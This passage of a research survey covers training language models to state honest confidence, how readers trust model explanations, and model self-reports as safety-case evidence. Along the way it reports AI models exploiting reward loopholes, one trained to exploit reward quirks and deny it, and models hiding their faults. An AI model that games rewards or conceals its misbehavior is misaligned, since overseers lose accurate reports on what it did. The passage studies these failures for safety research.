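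The longer review is therefore slightly weaker evidence if the user reads only the verdict, but it also gives the user something to test. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the program on 35 and 21, showed that the program would repeat the same step forever, and fixed it by moving one term. A user can confirm this by running both versions. When the reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. Testing the fixes can also expose bad criticism. One filter overturned a rejection if the proposed fix failed or changed nothing. It reversed 62 of 195 false rejections but left about two thirds in place.

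## Training models to revise their confidence truthfully

Prompting a model to doubt its answer does not teach it to recognize when the doubt is justified. Training can teach this if the reward depends on the confidence the model states, but most rewards do not.

### Why ordinary rewards don't teach honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gets the same reward for answering "Jefferson" with 55% confidence as with 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward also encourages guessing, because a lucky guess scores the same as real knowledge and an admission of ignorance scores the same as a mistake.

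They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. ECE was 0.37, the same as the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. ECE also matched the share of wrong answers on six other sets of questions, at 0.46, so the model had apparently become certain of every answer.

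A reward based on human ratings could be worse. If raters prefer a confident tone and can't easily check the answer, the model gets a higher reward for sounding more confident, whether or not it is right.

### A reward for stating the true probability

Suppose instead that the reward is 1 − (c − r)², where c is the stated confidence and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

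p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.76 on average, while stating either 95% or 25% scores about 0.64. Understating confidence by 35 points therefore lowers the model's average score as much as overstating it by 35 points.

The middle term rewards discrimination. Suppose a model learns to split those 60% answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. If it states those percentages as its confidence, its average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.85.

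Squaring the difference matters because a reward of 1 − |c − r| would teach the model to exaggerate. If an answer had a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% would earn an average of 0.52, while stating 100% would earn 0.60.

The squared reward has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. The model can deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive the full reward of 1. Researchers have closed this loophole either by adding a reward for correctness or by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately.

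### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues added the two rewards:

reward = r − (c − r)²

If the model states its true probability of being right, p, this averages p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36, while the Napoleon answer gets 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

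Some rules that reward honest probabilities fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, the model would score 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is its stated confidence. Answers given with an honest 60% confidence would average −0.07, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and state 0% confidence, which would score 0.

For each training question, the researchers removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The table compares this model with the untrained model, the model rewarded only for correctness, and a separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

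| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

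The combined reward improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA is modest, because the average probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.72 for the model trained only on correctness. The model may also have achieved some of the 0.69 by noticing that a needed paragraph was missing, which is good evidence but doesn't require checking the answer. On the other sets, the token probabilities reached only 0.60, so the trained confidence was clearly more useful there. Its ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

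The researchers also measured the effects of the reward and the written analysis separately. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis and 0.03 with it. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, and the analysis added a little. The researchers don't report AUROC for this comparison, so the analysis may only have brought average confidence closer to average accuracy.

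A second model, trained on mathematics, transferred less well to other subjects. Its AUROC was 0.67 on mathematical questions, compared with 0.47 for training on correctness alone, and 0.60 on other subjects, compared with 0.52. Showing the model 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek's R1 before this training raised its AUROC to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

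### Training a separate judgment after the answer

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a method they call post-thinking. The model solves a problem, writes a short critical assessment of its solution and ends with a probability that the answer is correct. The solution earns a reward for correctness. The assessment earns a separate reward, equal to one minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer would therefore lose the reward for the solution.

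They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong solution for it to assess four times each. Without this balancing, the model would gain little from telling right solutions from wrong ones. A model that gets 94% of its answers right can score 0.94 by always stating 94% confidence, and perfect judgment would add only 0.06. When half the solutions are wrong, always stating 50% scores 0.75, and perfect judgment adds 0.25.

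The table first gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, then gives the results for GPQA-Diamond alone. The researchers asked the first two models for their confidence in a second call.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, GPQA-Diamond | AUROC, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 0.278 | 0.674 | 0.482 | 0.577 |
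| Correctness only | 78.0% | 0.195 | 0.610 | 0.412 | 0.596 |
| Correctness and post-thinking | 79.1% | 0.107 | 0.836 | 0.181 | 0.760 |

Training on correctness alone lowered expected calibration error (ECE) but made the model's confidence less useful for finding mistakes. ECE fell only because the model got more answers right, which brought its accuracy closer to its very high confidence. Post-thinking improved both measures, even on science questions, which its training did not include.

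On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Tan and colleagues' figures imply that the trained model still gave at least 50% confidence to about 70% of its wrong solutions, along with about 98% of its right ones. Right solutions were therefore roughly 1.4 times as likely as wrong ones to pass that threshold, a likelihood ratio about the same as that of Gemma's endorsements of its trivia answers. A higher threshold does better. Averaged over the five sets, accepting only solutions with at least 75% confidence made the accepted answers about 10 points more accurate, and the model still answered more than 80% of the time.

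A related experiment shows that whether a model catches its own error can depend on how it checks the answer. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to end with "Correct" or "Incorrect" instead of a probability. In one case, the model substituted its solution back into the original equation, found that the two sides didn't match, and rejected the answer. In another, it recalculated the remainder of a polynomial the same way as before, got the same wrong value of 13, and accepted it.

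### Learning from confidence labels

A simpler approach is to train a model on the confidence it should have stated. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had two small models answer each of several hundred GSM8K problems ten times. If seven attempts were right, the confidence label was 70%. They trained the models to produce these labels after answering, and applied the training only to the words that state the confidence. The training did not reward or demonstrate checking an answer.

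The models started checking their answers even though they weren't trained to. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of responses containing a check rose from under 1.5% before training to 20% after. Responses were longest when confidence was lowest. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence, so training one can change the other.

On GSM8K, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. On MATH-500, a harder set not used in training, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 its AUROC barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.603, while its ECE fell from 0.379 to 0.259. The training mostly changed Qwen's level of confidence on MATH-500.

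The researchers also trained Llama with random labels. Its ECE was about 0.11, which is 0.05 higher than with the real labels, so random labels produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. A model can apparently learn a more accurate average confidence from labels that contain no information about individual questions. The real labels mattered more for checking, or at least for response length. Responses were about 49 tokens shorter with random labels than with real ones, so most of the increase in length disappeared.

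When Jang and colleagues asked the trained model for its confidence before it reasoned, calibration was broadly similar, so the checks may not be what makes the confidence accurate. The label measures how often the model solves a problem, so the model may recognize a hard problem, state low confidence and also write "let me double-check". A reader could then credit the check for an estimate that didn't depend on it.

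Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried similar labels on Gemma 3 4B after publicly registering the method and the criteria for success. The untrained model gave nearly all its trivia answers the highest confidence, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 of 2,000 questions on which its most common answer was right. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required the project to stop under the registered plan.

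The filter had removed almost every example with a low label, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 obtained from the uncertainty in the model's first token. In a control that shuffled the same labels between questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain must have come from the match between questions and labels.

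This second result is exploratory, because Cacioli chose the change after seeing the failure. The model also wasn't well calibrated. It almost always stated 95% or 5% confidence, but those answers were right 77.1% and 22.3% of the time, respectively. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%. The filtered version lost as much, which suggests that training on wrong answers doesn't cause the loss. The filter's problem also occurred when Tan and colleagues trained a model to judge whether its text was safe. As the text became safer, fewer unsafe examples remained, and the model began calling almost everything safe until they balanced the safe and unsafe examples.

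### Training on written critiques

A label marks a model's confidence as wrong without explaining why. *CritiCal* found that self-critique without training did little for calibration, and it also tested training on critiques by a stronger model. GPT-4o received a question, the student model's reasoning and confidence, and a reference solution, and explained whether the confidence was too high or too low. The student then learned to write that critique. The method used 2,000 training questions for each subject.

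Critiques helped more when there was more reasoning to criticize. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps, they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC from 0.612 to 0.644. Training it to state 80% confidence for right answers and 20% for wrong ones gave an ECE of 0.193 and an AUROC of 0.629, so the written explanation added only a little. On ComparisonQA, which tests single facts, critiques changed both measures by less than 0.003.

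Some of what the students learned also transferred to mathematics. Training on StrategyQA raised Qwen's AUROC on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, from 0.571 to 0.593. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on the same problems rose only from 0.274 to 0.350, so it still usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. *CritiCal* notes that this student ended up better calibrated than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the reference solution when it wrote the critiques, which makes this result less surprising.

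### Rewarding honest reports of faults

A proof can fail in many places, so one probability may be less useful than a list of its faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They trained the model to score its own proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The reward was

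0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of the assessment)

A model can earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof earns at least 0.76, so there is no advantage in deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting it. The last factor is meant to stop a model from giving the right score but inventing the faults. When Shao and colleagues used a similar factor to train the separate checker, the average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by another trained model.

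The trained model's scores helped it choose among its own proofs. It made 32 attempts at each problem from a 2024 olympiad shortlist, and the proofs it scored highest were much better than its average attempt. But the checker that judged them came from the same training process, so this experiment can't reveal faults that both the model and the checker miss. Human experts assessed the proofs from the model's most intensive searches. On problems it had not fully solved, the model had typically identified real faults in its proofs.

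The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its absolute difference from the checker's score. This rewards the model for predicting a grade, which is different from training it to state how sure it is of that grade. Shao and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC.

OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" applies a similar idea to misbehavior. According to Tan and colleagues, Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 to report, after its answer, where it had failed to follow its instructions. They rewarded the report for honesty, separately from the answer. Without this separation, admitting a fault could lower the reward for the answer, which would teach the model to hide its faults.

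Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, note that confessions missed little misbehavior. A low miss rate alone doesn't show that the confessions are accurate, because a model that confessed to everything would miss nothing.

### A style of doubt

The main objection to training models to revise their confidence is that they might learn to sound doubtful, or to lower their confidence by a suitable amount, without learning which of their answers are wrong.

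In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models learned that they were overconfident in general, but not which of their answers were more likely to be wrong. Without any training, each model played a 50-question game that scored its confidence, and then saw its record, including whether it had been overconfident, before every new question. Averaged over four models that also reasoned step by step, seeing the record lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.130, but AUROC also fell, from 0.692 to 0.677.

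The AUROC gains from training are harder to explain this way, but a model could produce them by recognizing difficult questions. Comparing several solutions to the same problem rules that out, because the difficulty is constant. Tan and colleagues did this with the Llama model that gives verdicts. On MATH-500, the solution the model rated highest was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for one picked at random. Some of that advantage could come from favoring the most common answer, which was right 63.1% of the time. Weighting each solution's vote by the model's verdict raised this to 65.3%, and improved accuracy on the other four sets by 0.7 to 2.6 points. The verdicts therefore contain some information about individual solutions beyond how much their answers agree.

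Dietz and colleagues ran a different test, using a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. They then trained an additional set of weights that is active only when the model reviews its answer. The best reviewer flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a quirk and 4.7% of those that didn't, compared with 46.1% and 1.7% for an ordinary Llama. A reviewer that had only learned to sound suspicious would have flagged far more of the responses that didn't exploit a quirk. None of the reviewer's training examples contained the quirks, so it must have used information about them already in the model. However, the result concerns concealed misbehavior, and a model with information about its quirks may still lack the information needed to recognize a wrong date.

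### Tasks that nobody can grade

The other objection is that the habit may hold only where there is an answer key. Tan and colleagues' results are mixed. The Qwen model trained to state a probability learned only from mathematics but also did well on science questions. The Llama model trained to give a verdict judged its answers to the same science questions correctly only 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. It tended to guess an option and reject any answer that differed from its guess. The two versions differ in both model and reward, so we can't tell why only one transferred.

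Qwen's confidence estimates also transferred to questions with no answer, although its training had included only answerable problems. One question says that a typhoon killed nine of Haley's trees and asks how many more trees died than survived, without giving the original number. Qwen assumed that none survived and answered nine. It then wrote in its assessment that the total was missing and gave its answer a 10% chance of being correct.

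Even these questions can be graded, because someone knows that the total is missing. Legal advice and research plans often have no agreed value of r, so researchers can't reward honest confidence directly or measure whether it has transferred. A trained checker can supply a grade, as it did for proofs. In their last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced all human labels with automatic ones, which they say agreed well with experts. But a model trained on a checker's grades learns to predict those grades, so where the checker is wrong, the honesty reward favors agreeing with it.

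The models that researchers trained to state their confidence better also had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may have more information about their own mistakes to express, but the mistakes they still make may also be harder for them to detect.

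## What reflection does to the reader's trust

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but many users never see that confidence. They decide whether to believe an answer by reading it and the text around it, such as the model's working or a defense of the answer. This text may help them spot mistakes, or it may only make them more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it is correct.

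### How much of a model's confidence reaches readers

Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answer questions and explain their answers. Readers then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, which readers never saw, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' internal confidence.

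Readers did respond to explicit wording. In a second experiment, their confidence rose as the opening of the models' explanations changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reflection could therefore help readers by making a model's wording more accurate. But readers would probably trust the wording just as much if reflection changed it from "somewhat sure" to "sure" without finding new evidence.

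Explaining an AI system's answer doesn't always make people more confident in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident when the system expressed high certainty (5.88 on a seven-point scale) than when it expressed low certainty (5.63), but explaining its verdict or its uncertainty made no measurable difference.

No study from 2026 or earlier seems to have shown readers a model's confidence in the same answer before and after reflection. The closest is *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), which tested visible self-correction. A chatbot called Drew told 120 people something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a second chatbot presented as an expert, or a web page corrected the mistake. All three corrections reduced belief in the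 false claim about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. One participant felt that the correction had reinforced their trust in Drew's accuracy.

Drew deserved some of that credit, because the researchers had made sure its correction was true. The experiment doesn't show how people react when a model "corrects" a right answer or reviews a wrong one and finds no fault. Visible checking can also reduce readers' trust. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of 18 people reading reasoning traces, some became more doubtful when a model kept checking itself.

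### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of supporting text on readers who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 participants to each of five presentations:

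- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not

Only the trace contains R1's own reflection. In one example, R1 applies a shortcut for a type of integral, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and derives the rule before continuing. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided version, V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The experiment tests how people react to text that resembles a model's reflection, and participants never saw a stated confidence.

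The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a reader accepts as correct that are in fact wrong. To see whether a presentation informs readers or only persuades them, we also need to know how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Let *s* be the share of right answers that readers accepted and *f* the share of wrong ones. Half the answers were right, so

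accuracy = ½·s + ½·(1 − f)

f = 1 + s − 2 × accuracy

For the reasoning trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, so readers accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. The table gives the same calculation for every presentation. The paper also reports these rates directly, and its figures are within about one percentage point of the derived ones.

| Shown to the reader | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | False trust | Accuracy of judgments |
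|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that reasoning traces are informative, although the researchers call both traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. Readers who saw the trace judged answers as accurately as those who saw a two-sided explanation. False trust was highest among readers who saw only the answer, even though the researchers also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. They attribute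 the high false trust in the answer-only group to those readers' limited knowledge of the subjects. But the other groups came from the same population, so their lower false trust suggests that the added text helped them.

The description fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5. The two-sided explanation helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more trusting overall. They accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with the answer alone, but about 7 points more of the right answers and 6 points fewer of the wrong ones.

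All these differences are uncertain. Each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 95% interval around each acceptance rate is roughly 10 points either way. The 6-point drop with the two-sided explanation could be anything from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 8. The trace's effect on right answers is clearer, with an interval of about 2 to 28 points. But the evidence that the trace made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones is weak, since the gap between the two acceptance rates grew by 13 points, give or take 19. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because each participant contributed several judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues report no intervals or significance tests for these comparisons.

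A larger experiment found a similar pattern for one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. In both experiments, an argument for an answer persuaded readers whether the answer was right or wrong, but somewhat more when it was right.

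Explanations also discouraged people from asking for more information. When an answer was wrong, 65% of Kim and colleagues' participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one. When the answer was right, an explanation lowered the share from 71% to 28%. A persuasive review can therefore do further harm by discouraging readers from checking the answer themselves.

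### What false trust leaves out

False trust, like the value of a model's endorsement of its own answer, depends on both how often the model is right and how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model were right 90% of the time and readers still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers. False trust would then be between 7% and 9% for all five presentations, even though readers would be no better at spotting mistakes. Judging answers this way would also make little sense, because readers of the two-sided explanation would judge about 66% of the answers correctly, whereas someone who accepted every answer unread would judge 90% correctly. Readers who knew how accurate the model was would presumably accept more of its answers, but the comparison shows how much that knowledge would help.

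False trust can also be low because readers reject nearly every answer, so the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more informative than false trust alone.

Readers' impressions of the explanations weren't a reliable guide either. Participants found the reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 87% of the answers. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct, compared with 56% when they found it helpful. Participants seem to have treated being able to follow the reasoning as a reason to believe the answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful most often, in 83%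 of cases, although these were written by a model that hadn't produced the answers.

### Errors that readers miss

Readers can use a flaw in the reasoning only if they notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a situation, along with an AI model's reasoning about whether the behavior in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

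Readers reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contained a contradiction, 66% where it contained an invented detail, and 39% where it was missing a step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, almost as high as the 3.23 from those who had read sound reasoning. Readers who noticed a planted error rated their trust at 1.99. Some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, so the 39% could understate how well readers catch gaps that matter.

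This is a problem for reflection because models also find missing steps hard to notice. Six models that Park and colleagues tested caught 30% to 68% of missing steps and 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but with it the model also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. If a model skips a step and then overlooks the gap in its review, a person reading the review is unlikely to notice it.

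Confident wording seemed to make readers less critical. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words like "definitely" and "clearly". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone stops readers from noticing errors. But the percentages appear to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, since the average across tones is about 46%, compared with 58% for flawed reasoning alone. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false reports of errors as well as correct ones. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that readers did miss more real errors.

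Kim and colleagues also found that readers agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, Theta says that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gives the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Still, a review that removes contradictions without correcting the answer could make a mistake harder for readers to detect.

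### Why arguments on both sides can help

A model can write a fluent defense of almost any answer, so the existence of a defense says little about whether the answer is right. Readers have to judge how strong it is, and they have nothing to compare it with. Seeing the opposing case gives them a comparison. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness is the sum of the writer's fluency, F, and the real evidence for its side, E. A reader of one argument sees only F + E and can't tell how much is fluency. With an argument on each side, the difference is

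(F + E_for) − (F + E_against) = E_for − E_against

If a model argues equally well for both sides of a claim, its fluency favors neither. Many readers seem to allow for fluency by comparing the two arguments, though not precisely. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged claims with the help of GPT-3.5. When they saw arguments for and against a claim, they most often explained their decision by saying which side was stronger (42% of explanations). In another 27%, they noted that both arguments ended up supporting the same conclusion.

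One claim, which is true, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5's argument against it was that people had proposed future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited. The argument also cited Neptune's 14 moons as "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13 moons". A reader can see without knowing any astronomy that this argument is bad, which is a good reason to believe the claim.

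Two-sided explanations may also make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people rely less on wrong answers when checking an explanation takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. In the case against the answer to Palod and colleagues' integral problem, the correct choice would be B instead of A if one smaller integral came to −1 instead of 1, so the reader has a single value to check. But much of the rest of that case consists of generic warnings that someone might misapply a rule or forget a factor of one half, which is true of almost any solution. As with models that look for faults in their own work, such warnings could lower trust in right and wrong answers alike.

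Two-sided explanations also have a cost. In Si and colleagues' experiment, they raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that the one-sided explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. If *a* is the share of claims that the model gets right, the two-sided version gives more correct judgments overall only if

0.21·(1 − a) > 0.14·a

which means that *a* must be below 60%. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so readers would have done better overall with its one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues' results give nearly the same threshold, about 61%, for choosing a two-sided explanation over a one-sided one. Their model was right exactly half the time, a setting that favors the two-sided version.

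The two-sided explanation is better up to a higher level of model accuracy when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If it is five times as bad, that level is about 88%, based on Si and colleagues' figures. Their experiment may also overstate the drawback of two-sided explanations, because only readers of the one-sided version saw which verdict the model favored.

Outside evidence can also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When Kim and colleagues gave readers links to sources instead of an explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67% to 73% and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78% to 68%. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read Wikipedia passages did about as well as those who read arguments on both sides, with 79% accuracy on the claims the model got right and 54% on those it got wrong. But the Wikipedia readers took two and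 a half minutes per claim, while people who read a one-sided explanation took one minute.

### Whether readers learn from experience

Someone who uses a model every day might learn to discount its reassurances if they are often wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants prompted to argue for particular answers. In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that was either right every time or wrong every time. For each student, the researchers then chose a fifth question that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

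Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose assistant had been reliable in the first four adopted its wrong answer in the fifth, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Among students who did not learn the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without feedback, the assistant's earlier record had no measurable effect on whether students trusted its fifth answer.

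The assistant's arguments again both informed and misled students. On the final question, conversations persuaded 42% of students to adopt the wrong answer, compared with 17% for a bare recommendation. But on the earlier questions, among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversations were more convincing when the assistant was right (81%) than when it was wrong (48%). Bare recommendations showed no such difference. The students apparently picked up some evidence from the arguments but didn't use it later to judge the assistant's reliability.

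These assistants were instructed to persuade, and a model reviewing its own answer normally isn't, but the lesson about feedback probably still applies. People often ask a model about things they can't easily check, so they may never learn how many of the answers that passed its review were wrong. A developer could provide some of that feedback by showing how often answers that passed such a review were right on similar questions. People who review safety evidence need the same kind of record before they rely on what a model reports about itself.

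## Model introspection as evidence in a safety case

In industries where a failure can kill people, developers often have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that some uses of the most advanced AI systems fit the usual definition of safety-critical. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

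Suppose a developer wants a model to change a hospital's appointment software without a person reviewing every change. The claim might be that fewer than one change in a thousand will lose an appointment. The evidence might be the results of several thousand test changes, and the argument would explain why those tests resemble the hospital's real work. The model's reports about itself could also be evidence. The model might state 98% confidence in a change, flag its own error, or answer a question about its aims and conduct, such as whether it took a shortcut its instructions prohibited.

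A model's reports about its own conduct matter more as models become more capable. When AISI planned its work on safety cases, it considered capability tests sufficient for the models that existed then, because they couldn't cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer has to show that the model won't use them, and asking the model is an obvious first step.

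### The five premises

Suppose the developer's evidence is that the model reviewed its changes and reported no faults. This supports the claim only if several things are true:

1. The model holds information about the fault, if there is one.
2. That information causes the model's report.
3. The model reports what it finds.
4. All of this holds in deployment as it did in tests.
5. If the model reviews its work several times, each review adds independent evidence.

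Failures of the first three premises compound. Let *i* be the share of faults that the model holds information about. Let *g* be the share of those where the information reaches the process that writes the report, and *h* the share of those that the model then discloses. The share of all faults that it reports is

i × g × h

With rates of 80%, 70% and 90%, the model reports only about 50% of its faults (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9), although none of the rates looks alarming by itself.

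### Information about the fault

Miao and Ungar's probes showed that models often hold information about their mistakes that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. But some mistakes come from missing or false knowledge. A model that hasn't been told a clinic closes on alternate Fridays can't flag a change that books patients on those days, however carefully it reviews its work.

A model also can't use introspection to report what it did in earlier conversations. It has no record of them unless the developer supplies one, and a model reading a log is interpreting a document, much as another model could.

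A developer can test this premise only with faults that somebody has already found or planted. The developer therefore learns little about faults nobody has thought of, which are often the most important ones for a safety case to rule out. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that self-reports can't establish the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives.

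### Whether the information causes the report

A model can produce a true report about itself by imitating the many human explanations of human reasoning in its training data, without drawing on its own reasoning. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore count a report as introspection only if it matches what the model does (faithfulness) and was caused by the process it describes (grounding).

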